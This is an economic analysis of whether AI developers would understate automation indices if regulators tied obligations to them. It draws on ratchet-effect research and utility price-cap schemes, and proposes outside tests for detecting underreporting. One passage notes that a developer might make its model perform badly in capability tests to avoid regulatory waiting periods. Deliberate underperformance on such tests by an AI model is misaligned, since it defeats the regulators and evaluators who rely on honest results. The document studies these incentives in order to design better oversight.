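Laboratory experiments let researchers control what each side knows. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had students and managers in China play a game between firms and a planner. The managers had dealt with this situation in their own work. Theory predicted pooling, with productive firms imitating unproductive ones. The players moved towards this outcome slowly and never fully reached it.

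The slow learning fits poorly with the reporting model, in which a developer may understate its first report more than any other. Real developers might report candidly at first and start understating only after a high figure had hurt them. If they reported once a year, that change could take years.

Two other results suggest AI companies would learn faster than the typical player. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied the payments by five, players behaved more strategically from the start. Managers also behaved more strategically when the instructions described the game in terms of planners and managers rather than abstractly, though the wording made little difference to students. AI companies have far more at stake than players in a laboratory experiment, and they employ people who know how regulators respond to information.

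Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether competition in the labour market protects workers who reveal how productive they are. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. In a competitive market, an employer who responds to high output by demanding more may lose the worker to another employer, so workers have less reason to hide their productivity.

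An AI developer cannot usually choose another regulator in this way, although it may be able to move some of its research abroad. If governments competed to host AI research, the threat of leaving could protect a developer that reported candidly from heavier obligations. It would also protect a developer whose automation was dangerous enough to justify those obligations.

Competition does not help in every case. Firms tend to cut the rate per piece once workers who discover a faster method start earning a lot, so workers restrict their output and keep good ideas to themselves. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) shows that this is inevitable in a competitive environment, but that firms can sometimes win workers' cooperation where competition is weaker. Carmichael and Macleod find support in the history of nineteenth-century English cotton spinning.

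Both results could hold because some workers may be hiding talent and others a new method. Workers can take their talent to another employer, but a firm can keep using a method after its inventor leaves. AI research automation resembles both cases. A developer keeps its models and staff if it moves, but a detailed report on how it automated its research could help its rivals.

### When only the figure changes

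Planters and teachers had to do less to look less capable. Company managers can often lower their reported profit without doing anything differently, because profit depends partly on estimates. For example, a manager can assume that more customers will fail to pay their bills, which lowers profit now and raises it later, when the customers pay after all.

In *Empirical Tests of Budget Ratcheting and Its Effect on Managers' Discretionary Accrual Choices* (2002), Leone and Rock studied this behaviour using data from the business units of a large multinational. When a unit beat its budget, its next budget rose by more than it would have fallen after a miss of the same size. Managers responded by choosing accounting estimates that held down reported profit in unusually good years.

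An invented example shows why a temporary success would worry managers. Suppose a unit normally earns 100 and has a profit budget of 100. Its budget rises by 80% of any excess but falls by only 30% of any shortfall. If the unit earns 110 in one lucky year, its next budget is 108. When profit returns to 100, the unit misses that budget by 8, and the following budget falls only to 105.6, which it will miss again if profit stays at 100. The manager could have avoided both misses by keeping the extra 10 out of the lucky year's accounts.

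This is close to what a self-reporting AI developer could do, because an index of automation levels, like profit, depends on the judgement of someone inside the company. But Leone and Rock studied a single company, and researchers can only estimate which accounting choices managers made for strategic reasons. A developer would also gain less from underreporting, because it cannot add the unreported automation to a later year's figure.

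Officials in Chinese cities had a reason to overstate their figures. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that cities exaggerated their economic performance more as the top official's first term went on, with a peak in its last year. A ratchet could produce this timing, because an official who exaggerates early faces higher expectations for the rest of the term, while one who exaggerates in the last year may leave them to a successor. The reporting model produced a similar pattern, with a final report above the true figure.

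A simpler explanation is that officials wanted to look good just before their superiors decided whom to promote. The study attributes the manipulation to competition for promotion and finds that exaggeration improved an official's chances. Rivals also encouraged one another to exaggerate. AI developers who compete for investors might also rate their own work more generously because their rivals had.

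People can also change a figure by changing what it covers. Macartney cites research on schools that faced fixed targets and exempted disadvantaged pupils from tests, which raised the average score although no pupil had learned more. Fixed targets involve no ratchet, but a developer under a ratchet could lower its index in the same way, by leaving out its most automated projects.

Understatement is harder to prove than reduced effort, because a researcher needs to know the true figure. The planting firm counted every tree and North Carolina's pupils took standardised tests, so researchers had independent measures of output. To detect understatement by an AI developer, they would need a comparable measure, such as an outside evaluator's ratings of the same projects. Even then, they would have to distinguish understatement motivated by future obligations from honest disagreement about what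 it means for AI to "lead".

### Pollution standards and rivals' costs

Pollution control is the closest parallel to AI regulation, because regulators often learn from companies what is technically possible and then require it. In *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988), Yao modelled this as a game between a regulator and the car industry. The industry knows more than the regulator about how hard it would be to build cleaner cars, and rapid progress would show the regulator that a stricter standard is feasible. The industry therefore has a reason to invest less in research at first, so that the regulator concludes progress is difficult.

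Puller reached a different result in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006), which considered competing companies that face a common standard. A company that finds a cheaper way to reduce pollution may want the regulator to know, because a stricter standard would raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

Suppose a car maker invents a filter that it can fit for \$50 a car, while its rivals would have to spend \$200 a car to cut emissions by the same amount. If the regulator requires this cut from everyone and the price of a car rises by \$120, the inventor gains \$70 a car and its rivals lose \$80, leaving aside any change in sales. The inventor should therefore show the filter to the regulator. But if its rivals can copy the filter for \$50 and the price rises by only \$40, every company loses \$10 a car, so the inventor would do better to keep the filter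 secret.

Both papers are theoretical, so they explain when companies would hide or reveal an innovation but don't measure how often they do. They also identify a choice that matters for AI, which is whether one developer's report can change the obligations of others. If it can't, a high figure burdens only the developer that reports it, which gives that developer the usual reason to understate. If a report can raise the standard for the whole industry, a company that already has good security and oversight might welcome that, and could even exaggerate its automation to persuade the regulator to act.

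In that case, the regulator would have trouble interpreting a high figure. It might come from a candid company, from one trying to impress investors, or from one hoping to burden its competitors. A low figure would also be ambiguous, since a company with weak oversight would have reason to understate its automation, whatever the true level.

### A few developers, reporting once or twice a year

The leading AI developers are few and large, know much more than regulators about their own technology, and would compile their own figures. Car makers are also few, large and better informed than regulators about their technology, but a regulator can test a car's exhaust for itself. The multinational's business units reported once a year and relied on judgement, as AI developers would, but head office owned the units and so could demand their records or replace their managers.

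The planters and schools look less like AI developers, but they provide better evidence that future standards caused people to hold back. The closest equivalent to their behaviour in AI research is a half-hearted test of what a new model can do.

If regulators based a common standard on the industry average, having few developers would strengthen the incentive to underreport. With five developers, each would lower the average by a fifth of a point for every point it left out of its own report. A planter in a crew of eight had less influence than that, and those planters still held back a great deal.

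Having few reported figures would also make a ratchet effect hard to detect. Five developers reporting twice a year would produce only 40 figures in four years, while Macartney had test scores from hundreds of schools over more than a decade. The developers' methods and models would probably change several times in that period, and each change could move the index more than the ratchet effect did.

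## Whether the premises hold for AI developers

The argument that AI developers would understate their automation has five premises:

1. The regulator uses this year's figure to set next year's obligations, because the figure says something about next year.
2. A higher report costs the developer more in later obligations than it earns from investors, customers and recruits.
3. Developers care enough about later years for those obligations to affect what they report now.
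4. A developer can lower its figure without much trouble.
5. The regulator is worse off when developers respond in this way.

Soviet planning came close to satisfying all five. For AI, much depends on how a legislature writes the rule.

### Figures that go out of date

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A regulator that had used the February figure to set obligations for August would have treated the company's research as barely automated. Extrapolating would not have helped much either, since another 26-fold increase would take the share to 676%, which is impossible. If figures go out of date this quickly, a regulator might reasonably ignore them, and developers would then have no reason to misreport them.

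Replacing old figures faster does not remove the incentive, though. If each report sets the whole of next year's standard (λ = 1), an extra point raises the developer's obligations by a full point, but for only one year. At a discount rate of 10%, this costs the developer 0.91*c*, compared with 0.83*c* when λ is 0.5. The cost is higher still if the regulator follows the trend by adding the growth since last year's report to this year's figure. An extra point then raises next year's obligations by two points and lowers the following year's by one, which costs 0.99*c* in present value.

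Reports can also reveal lasting facts about a developer. A developer that has learned to hand whole projects to AI agents will still know how next year, even if its automation percentage has changed. But if every leading developer is going to reach 90% automation within two years, the regulator can learn little from an early gap between them about what each will need.

The incentive to shade the index disappears if the regulator sets obligations by testing each model instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules of this kind in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation, including what he calls speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve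 the next generation. The authorities could extend the wait, or stop a developer from training or deploying a model that fell short of the safety standard for its capabilities.

A capable model would trigger these duties no matter how much of the developer's research AI had done. The developer might therefore want its model to do badly in tests, or might improve its models in steps too small to start the wait. It would have a reason to lower its automation index only if officials consulted the index when deciding whether to extend the wait.

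### High figures that nobody demanded

Anthropic has published high figures although no law required it to. In June 2026 it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity and that the fourfold figure was probably somewhat high. Even so, a company worried about the consequences of high figures could have withheld them all.

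Anthropic may have had more to gain by publishing its results than by withholding them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes fourteen ways to track automated research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results might go unpublished. Investors are an obvious audience for strong results. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted in September that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share offering while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. The company listed on the Nasdaq in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

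High figures could also support a case for regulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic released its index within days of an essay in which Amodei called for government rules and a wider slowdown. Critics have accused the company of trying to slow competitors through regulation, and some experts dismiss its warnings as marketing (both mentioned in Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*). The company says it publishes the figures because the public needs the information. The figures are equally consistent with all of these motives.

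Not all of these benefits weaken the ratchet. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. If recruits admire a company for publishing its automation at all, the company could earn the same admiration by reporting 20% as by reporting 26%. That would be a reason to publish, but not to publish a higher number. The reward *v* in the reporting model grows with the reported figure, and only a reward of this kind offsets the future disadvantage of a higher report.

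Economists call such opposing pressures countervailing incentives. *Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) studies cases in which someone with private information wants to overstate it in some circumstances and understate it in others. Suppose a regulator reimburses a firm for the costs it claims. A firm with new machinery has fixed costs of \$100 and makes each unit for \$1, while a firm with old machinery has fixed costs of \$60 and makes each unit for \$2. If the regulator orders 60 units, the firm with new machinery can claim to have old machinery and collect \$180 for work that costs it \$160. If the regulator orders 20 units, the firm with old machinery can gain \$20 by making the opposite claim. If the regulator orders 40 units, both firms' costs are \$140, so neither gains by lying. A regulator may therefore prefer to order the same quantity from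 every firm rather than vary the order with what each firm says about itself.

An AI developer's incentives to overstate and understate its automation could balance at some level. Suppose that each reported point earns \$0.5 million from investors, while the future cost of a point rises with the report and reaches \$0.5 million at 30%. If misreporting is as costly as in the earlier examples, a developer whose true figure is 30% reports it accurately. One at 10% reports 12.9% to look more advanced, and one at 50% reports 47.1% to avoid obligations. The reports would make developers look more alike than they are, and the regulator could not correct them all by adding the same amount.

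A developer's behaviour before any duties exist is therefore weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. In the basic reporting model, the developer overstates by two points when no obligations depend on its report, because only *v* affects what it reports. Under a permanent rule, the same developer, with the same staff and honesty, understates by 6.3 points. Anthropic published its index in a week when, as Ghaffary reports, President Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The company therefore had little reason to expect an early federal response to a high number.

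That assumption has since become less safe. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The bill's supporters could use a high automation figure as evidence. Anthropic will therefore face a greater threat of regulation when it publishes its next reports than it did with its first.

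Reporting an honest figure early limits how far a developer can understate later ones. Anthropic has published a figure of 26%, so it would have to explain a fall to 18%. Understating growth would be easier, because outsiders have no firm expectation of how fast the figure should rise.

### Companies in a hurry

A developer that expects the next two years to settle who leads the industry might care little about its obligations in 2030. With λ at 0.5, a discount rate of 100% a year lowers the future cost of a higher report from 0.83*c* to 0.33*c*. In the numerical example, this reduces the understatement from 6.3 points to 1.3, and a rate of 200% eliminates it.

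Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect. Some people in the industry expect AI to change so much within a few years that current rules will no longer matter. If a developer with a discount rate of 10% also saw a 50% chance each year that this would happen, it would behave as if its discount rate were 120%.

Even very impatient developers would have some reason to understate, because the burden of reporting a higher figure begins soon. At a discount rate of 100%, three quarters of the future burden from an extra point falls in the first year. A first report affects obligations more when it also serves as the opening standard, and a developer with the same discount rate would understate that report by 4.7 points.

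Impatience can also make an obligation more expensive. Suppose that a high report leads to a two-month wait before a developer can use a new model worth \$1 billion to it. Measured when the wait begins, the delay costs a developer with a discount rate of 10% about \$16 million and one with a rate of 100% about \$109 million, nearly seven times as much. Although the impatient developer gives next year's obligations less weight, its future cost of a higher report is still almost three times as large. Discounting the future therefore protects the regulator fairly well when the obligations are paperwork and audits, but badly when they are delays.

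Outsiders cannot observe a company's discount rate, and its actions can have several explanations. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions). According to Mynavi News, it also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. A company that cared only about the next few months would be unlikely to do this. But the announcement could also immediately improve Anthropic's standing with recruits, officials and the public, so these steps do not show that it puts much weight on costs several years away.

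### Room for judgement

The headline figure in Anthropic's index depends on the line between AI that "collaborates" under close direction and AI that "leads" under human supervision. Neither definition specifies what counts as one task. Suppose an engineer asks Claude why a training run is slow. Claude finds the cause and suggests three fixes, the engineer picks one, and Claude implements and tests it. A rater could reasonably count this as one task and call it collaboration, because the engineer made the main decision, or count it as three tasks, two of which Claude led.

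The share of work that Claude is reported to lead also depends on how the work is sampled. If Claude leads 40 pieces of work that take an hour each, and people lead 60 that take three hours each, Claude leads 40% of the work by number but 18% by hours. Anthropic drew on internal records that include Slack messages, which people write mainly for one another. Agents that pass results straight to other agents may leave few such messages, so a sample of Slack conversations could miss some of the most automated work without anyone intending it. A developer that wanted a lower figure could choose not to correct the omission.

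When a developer's own models do the rating, small changes to their instructions can change the result substantially. Suppose a company's true shares are 64% at AL3 and 26% at AL4, close to Anthropic's published shares, and its rating model wrongly promotes 10% of the AL3 work and wrongly demotes 20% of the AL4 work. The company would report 27.2% at AL4, which is nearly right because the errors nearly cancel. New instructions to choose the lower level when in doubt would sound cautious, but the model might then promote only 2% of the AL3 work and demote 40% of the AL4 work, and the company would report 16.9%.

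Measures of acceleration leave as much room. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* estimates how much faster AI progress becomes when AI does the equivalent of making a company's employees run several times faster. It assumes that two fifths of progress comes from software, and that a shortage of computing power removes a share *b* of the benefit. If employees run *Y* times faster, overall progress speeds up by

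$$A = \frac{2}{5}\bigl[(Y-1)(1-b)+1\bigr]+\frac{3}{5}$$

When *Y* is 3 and *b* is 25%, progress is 1.6 times as fast. When *Y* is 5, progress is 2.2 times as fast if *b* is 25% and 1.8 times as fast if *b* is 50%. If a duty begins when the pace of progress doubles, a developer could stay below that threshold by estimating that its chip shortage is more severe, and an outsider would have trouble proving the estimate wrong.

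Falsifying the records outright would be much riskier, because many employees would know, and some leave and speak publicly. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. An evaluator can also check automated ratings by running the same instructions on the same records. These safeguards work better against lies and sudden changes than against a strict definition that a developer adopts before its first report, publishes and applies consistently.

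Figures can also come out low without any instruction from management. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers asked about AI's part in important decisions might understate it to protect their reputations. They also note that staff who are used to AI may expect a larger speed-up before they consider it meaningful. These staff may even stop counting a task that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

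### When a low figure is good news

When a Soviet factory held back production, the planner got fewer bricks, but a fall in automation may be what a safety regulator wants. If a developer keeps people involved in more decisions, or delays using a new model to build its successor, the reported figure is lower because the research is less automated. Underreporting leaves the research as automated as before and changes only what the regulator knows about it.

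Anthropic is trying out restraint of the first kind. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work if it has found the model safe to use internally. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a reporting rule led developers to wait in this way, the ratchet effect would partly achieve what the regulator wants.

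However, a developer that limited automation because of a reporting rule might not cut the most dangerous work. It would cut the automated work it valued least, which might be safety research. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of computing power was twice as large in AI-driven research as in AI research overall, so an equal cut to all AI-driven work would have reduced safety research disproportionately. Cutting automation can also weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues note that automating routine tasks can free researchers to check results, and that AI systems' logs make their work easier to audit than a person's.

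Restraint by one company may also let a less careful rival take the lead. In the statement that Rambler reproduces, Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone would change almost nothing except who leads. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but a regulator would still want to know who gains when a cautious developer slows down.

Even a regulator that welcomes restraint has to find out whether it has occurred. Suppose two developers each had a true figure of 30 last year and each report 24 this year. One has put people back in charge of some projects, while the other has adopted a stricter definition of "leads". The regulator would lighten the obligations of both. That would be right for the first developer, but the second would have lighter safeguards for research that was as automated as before. The regulator also loses its baseline for judging whether its rules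 work, because the reported figure falls by the same amount whether a developer automates less or only changes its definition.

If a developer reports a lower figure because it held back on automation, the regulator needs to make sure that it held back on the right activities. If the developer only reported less automation than it used, the regulator needs a better measurement or a weaker link between reports and obligations.

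### Tests an outsider could run

No single pattern in the figures would prove understatement, but some would justify a closer look.

**A break when duties begin.** In the reporting model, the start of duties makes a developer switch from overstating its automation to understating it, so its reported growth that year falls 8.3 points short of its true growth. That shortfall would be easy to miss in a series that rises 25 points in six months, as Anthropic's did. An analyst would do better to compare developers that the duties cover with similar ones that they do not. A break can also occur without misreporting, because a new law might define automation more strictly than the company did. If the company still has its old records, the analyst can ask it to rate them by both definitions. The developer might also really have cut its automation when the duties began.

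If heavier duties start at 40% automation, several reports of 38% or 39% could be a sign of underreporting. The true figures may also lie close together, because leading developers use similar methods and models of similar ability, or some developers may deliberately keep their automation below the threshold. If the legislature raised the threshold to 50% and the reported figures rose to just below it within a year, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. An analyst would still have to inspect the work itself to tell whether developers were limiting their automation or underreporting it.

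A developer's reported results can vary less than honest sampling should produce. Suppose a developer rates a new random sample of 400 tasks for each report, and AI leads 26% of its work. Each result would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two successive results would typically differ by about 3 points even if nothing had changed. A series that stayed within half a point of a straight line for years would be too smooth. The developer might have a good reason for this, such as rating all its work instead of a sample, following the same projects over time or publishing a moving average, and it should be able to show which applies. Steady growth by itself is weak evidence of a problem, because engineers may adopt new tools gradually.

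A developer whose reporting obligations are about to end has less reason to understate its figure. A sharp rise in its last report could be a sign that it understated earlier figures, or could result from the release of a much better model. If several developers' figures jumped in the same reporting round, even though they had released their models at different times, the expiry of the rule would be a better explanation than the releases. A developer whose figure didn't jump may still have understated earlier ones, since it might keep its last report low to avoid questions about them.

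**Divergence from other records.** Chan and colleagues propose several measures that an analyst could compare with an automation index. They include the capital share of the research budget; the share of computing power devoted to running models for internal use, which should rise as AI takes over research; and the number of researchers, which might fall. Outsiders can estimate headcount and some computing use from public sources, but the company would have to provide the rest.

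An analyst would have reason to question an index that stayed the same while these records changed, but each record can mislead. A company that spends \$8 billion on computing and \$2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on computing to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% with no change in automation. Internal use of models can grow because newer ones use more computing power for the same task. Headcount also depends on funding and the labour market. Chan and colleagues expect that it could stay high or even rise before full automation, because people remain the bottleneck in the work that AI cannot yet do.

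The comparison is more useful when an analyst has records from before the duties began. Suppose the index had usually risen by two points for each additional percentage point of a developer's computing power that went to internal use. If internal use rose by five percentage points in the first year of the duties and the index rose by only two points, the index would be about eight points lower than the old pattern implied. An outside evaluator could rate a sample of that year's projects by the old definition to see whether the gap closed.

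## Fixing obligations in advance

Outside checks can catch an understated figure only after a developer has published it. A regulator could also give developers less reason to understate their figures by limiting how soon or how much a high figure raises their obligations. Developers would have to believe that the limit would last, so the regulator would need a commitment device, a rule or institution that makes its promise credible.

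Regulators of telephone, water and electricity companies have used such devices since the 1980s, because these companies also face a ratchet. When a company cuts its costs, the regulator can lower its prices to match, and the company loses the benefit. So regulators set prices for several years at a time and let companies keep each saving for a fixed period. Britain's energy regulator, and Soviet planners before it, also let companies choose between different sets of terms.

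### Five-year price caps

In 1983 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecommunications (BT) and needed a way to control its prices. American regulators usually limited a utility's rate of return, which left the utility little to gain from cutting costs. Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, proposed a price cap called RPI − X instead. Each year BT could raise its average price by the rate of inflation, measured by the Retail Price Index, minus a fixed number X. With inflation at 5% and X at 3, prices could rise by 2%. A company that cut its costs faster than the cap required would keep the extra profit until the regulator reviewed the cap, typically after five years.

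Littlechild later had to apply the method himself as Britain's electricity regulator. *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024) describes how hard it was to leave a cap alone for five years. The government had set the first caps for the twelve electricity distribution companies in England and Wales with the aim of attracting investors. Until March 1995 the companies could raise prices in line with inflation or, in some cases, up to 2.5 percentage points faster. In June 1991 one of them announced profits 31% above the forecast in its prospectus. By March 1992 a parliamentary committee was demanding an early review, and newspapers were attacking Littlechild for failing to act.

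He refused to change the caps early. He argued that if he broke the promise, investors would demand higher returns, which would cost customers more than they gained from a price cut, and companies would ask for increases whenever their costs rose. He also considered seeking a voluntary price freeze, like the one BT had once offered its regulator. But if even one of the twelve companies had declined, he would have had to back down or override its cap. When the scheduled review came, he proposed unprecedented price cuts. The press thought them too small, and he reopened the review and tightened his proposals.

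Littlechild has an interest in defending his refusal, and the economist Dieter Helm criticised it at the time. Helm thought the companies would have kept cutting costs even if Littlechild had lowered their prices early, and that his refusal had let them do so more slowly. Littlechild now recommends more negotiation at the start, followed by quicker adjustment as conditions change.

An AI regulator would probably come under more pressure than he did. If a developer reported that AI was running most of its research, the public would be unlikely to accept four more years of light duties just because they were promised in an earlier decision.

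### Savings that waited for the review

Under a five-year cap, how long a company can profit from a saving depends on when it makes the saving. *Fine-tuning RPI* (2005), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes this problem in the water industry of England and Wales. A company could keep the benefit of a saving for four years if it made the saving in the first year of a cap, but for only one year if it waited until the fourth. Ofwat, the water regulator, also based each review on costs from about two years before the new prices began. A company therefore did best to save money just after that assessment year, because the regulator would not measure its costs again for years.

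Productivity in the industry followed this pattern at first, growing by 2.2% a year from 1992/93 to 1995/96, then by 1.3% a year until the next assessment year, 1997/98. Companies may have been holding back savings until Ofwat had taken its measurements. They may also have found the easiest savings soon after privatisation in 1989 and had fewer left later.

Holding back savings until the review can be expensive for customers, because regulators rely on what companies reveal. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultancy's assessment of British energy price controls, describes price control as a "repeated game". Customers gain a little when a company cuts its costs during one period, and gain more when the regulator uses those lower costs to set prices for the next. Because revealing lower costs leads to lower prices, the company has a reason to hide its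 savings.

### Five-year obligations for AI developers

Suppose that an AI regulator fixes each developer's obligations for five years, then sets the next five years' obligations equal to the figure in the developer's latest report. In the first four years of each period a developer can report whatever it likes without affecting its obligations. In the fifth, the review year, one more reported point adds a point of obligation in each of the next five years. At a discount rate of 10%, its future cost is

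$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{c}{1.1^j}\approx 3.79c$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of a point of obligation. Under yearly updating, with an updating weight of 0.5, every report has a future cost of 0.83$c$ a point. The review-year report therefore matters more than four times as much as any report under the yearly rule.

With the costs used earlier ($c$ of \$1 million, prestige worth \$0.2 million a point, and a misreporting cost that rises by \$0.1 million with each point), the developer would want to understate its review-year figure by 36 points. A developer whose true figure was 60 would report 62 for four years and then 24. Nobody would believe the 24, so it would have to understate by less, and it might also lower its true figure. If using less AI costs ten times as much as misreporting, it would cut its real automation by 3.6 points in the review year, compared with 0.6 under yearly updating.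 It could do this by withholding a new model finished in November from its researchers until January, much as a water company could delay a saving until Ofwat had finished measuring.

The regulator could instead base each period's obligations on the average of the previous five reports. An extra point in any one report would then raise obligations by a fifth of a point throughout the next five-year period. An extra point costs the developer 0.76$c$ if reported in the last year of a period and 0.52$c$ if reported in the first, because the new obligations are then four years further away. A developer whose true figure stayed at 30 would report 26.8, 26.3, 25.7, 25.1 and 24.4, and then return to 26.8 at the start of the next period, so its automation would seem to decline slowly and recover suddenly every five years.

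Averaging reduces the incentive to understate, but only because the obligations arrive later. If the developer cared equally about all years, it would lose $c$ on average for each reported point under all three rules. Under yearly updating, a reported point adds, in total, one point to later obligations for one year. Under averaging, it adds a fifth of a point for five years, which is the same total. When only the review-year report counts, the developer loses $5c$ for each point in that report and nothing for points in the other four. A fixed period mostly changes which reports raise later obligations, so it helps little if reports still determine the obligations in the next period.

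Some British regulators softened the change from one period to the next. When Ofwat reset its caps in 1994, it expected most water companies' real returns to fall from around 13% to between 6% and 7% over ten years. It called this a "glide path", which let companies give up their extra profits gradually. If an AI regulator moved obligations a fifth of the way towards the review-year figure in each year of the new period, and began the following period from the level they had reached, the future cost of a point in the review year would fall from 3.79$c$ to 3.16$c$. The developer would still owe the same total of five points, spread over nine years.

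Littlechild had earlier suggested giving all ten regional water authorities the same X, so that each would in effect compete against the others. The government gave them different limits because their costs and investment needs varied. An AI regulator could set one standard for five developers from the average of their review-year reports, which would reduce each developer's cost per point from 3.79$c$ to 0.76$c$. The regulator would then have to accept the same obligations for a developer that barely used AI in its research and one that had automated most of it.

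All these figures assume that the regulator does not change the obligations during the period. If a developer sees a one-in-four chance that its first-year report will lead the regulator to reset the remaining four years to match it, a point in that report costs 0.79$c$, almost as much as under yearly updating, before counting any effect on the next period. A regulator that promised five years of fixed obligations but seemed likely to change them under pressure would therefore get reports little better than if it had promised nothing.

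A fixed period works properly if the terms of the next one depend on something other than the developer's reports. In an RPI − X cap, X tightens the limit each year by an amount known in advance. Obligations could rise on a similar schedule, for example by ten points a year for every large developer. Someone would still have to choose the number. Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on the first X within a few weeks, but it took them about 15 months. At one point the Treasury wanted at least 3 and perhaps up to 7.5, while BT wanted no more than 1. They settled on 3.

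A schedule for AI would be even harder to get right. Anthropic's index rose so fast in 2026 that a five-year schedule written that January might have been badly out of date by the summer. Shorter periods would keep obligations more current, but if each period lasts only a year and starts from the latest report, the rule amounts to yearly updating with an updating weight of 1.

### Keeping every saving for the same time

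Australia and Britain found a way to stop companies from delaying savings because of an upcoming review, without making reviews less frequent. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) sets an electricity network's allowance for operating costs mainly from what the company spent in one recent year, the base year. The AER's *Efficiency Benefit Sharing Scheme for Electricity Network Service Providers* (2013) explains that a company can gain under this method by overspending in the base year, which raises its allowance for the whole of the next period, or by putting off lasting savings until the base year has passed.

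The AER's remedy is a carry-over scheme. A company keeps the benefit of a lasting saving for six years (the year it makes the saving and the next five), and customers get the benefit after that. If the next review would take the benefit away sooner, the regulator pays the company the difference during the next period.

Suppose a company has an allowance of \$100 million a year for five years, and the fourth year is the base year. The company finds a way to save \$10 million every year. The table shows how long it keeps the benefit.

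| Year in which the saving starts | Years kept without the scheme | Years added by the scheme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 (base year) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Without the scheme, the company could triple its gain, from \$20 million to \$60 million, by waiting from the fourth year to the fifth. Waiting under the scheme delays the gain without increasing it.

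The scheme also discourages overspending in the base year. If the company wastes \$10 million in that year, its allowance rises by \$10 million in each of the next five years, so without the scheme it would get back \$50 million. Under the scheme, it also pays a \$10 million penalty in each of the first four of those years, so it gets back only the \$10 million it wasted, six years later and without interest.

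The company's share of a permanent saving depends on the discount rate $r$. Six years of a saving are worth

$$1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^6}$$

of the value of having it forever. At a rate of 6% this is 30%, and at 3.8% it is 20%. The AER estimated the companies' share at about 30% in 2013. According to the AER's *Review of incentive schemes for networks* (2023), it had since fallen to about 20% because of changes in the rates of return that the AER uses. A promise defined in years can therefore become less valuable to a company although nobody has changed it.

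The evidence that the scheme works is encouraging, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Distributors' operating costs per customer fell by 30% in real terms between 2011/12 and 2020/21, from \$412 to \$287. But in the same decade the AER began comparing companies with one another and cutting the allowances of the least efficient. In 2013 it found no strong evidence that companies had been overspending in base years. An earlier version of the scheme already applied by then, so this does not show what companies would have done without it.

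Customers pay for the rewards. The operating-cost scheme and two others, for investment and reliability, raised network revenues by up to 2% over five years, or about \$1.2 billion. Consumer groups suspected that part of this money rewarded companies for inflating their forecasts and then spending less. The *Submission to the AER Review of Incentive Schemes for Regulated Networks* (2023) by PIAC, an Australian public interest law centre, argued that the schemes overpaid companies whose performance was average or worse. The AER made its investment scheme less generous to companies that spend far less than forecast, but left the operating-cost scheme unchanged. The AER's *Efficiency benefit sharing scheme* (2026) applies the operating-cost scheme to the Victorian distributor AusNet until 2031.

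Ofwat introduced a similar rule at its 1999 review, letting water companies keep every saving for five years. Oxera found that productivity grew by 2.4% a year in the two years after the 1997/98 assessment and by 5.0% a year in the two years after that, the point at which growth had previously slowed. If companies had simply been running out of easy savings, growth should not have sped up. But Ofwat also raised its efficiency target from 2% to 2.4% a year at the same review, and four measurements from one industry are too few to separate the effects of the two changes.

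### Reports that count only after a delay

An AI regulator could copy the carry-over scheme by promising that a report will not affect a developer's obligations until five years later than it would under yearly updating. Every future cost then arrives five years later, so at a discount rate of 10% the developer multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{1.1^5}\approx 0.62$$

The future cost of a higher report falls from 0.83$c$ to 0.52$c$. Because the delay is the same for every report, the developer has no special reason to look less automated in any particular year. The table compares this rule with the others, using the same costs as before to calculate the understatements. A minus sign means that the developer overstates.

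| Rule | Future cost of one more point at 10% | Understatement at 10% (points) | Future cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly updating | 0.83$c$ | 6.3 | 0.33$c$ |
| Review-year report sets five years | 3.79$c$ in the review year, otherwise 0 | 36 in the review year, otherwise −2 | 0.97$c$ in the review year, otherwise 0 |
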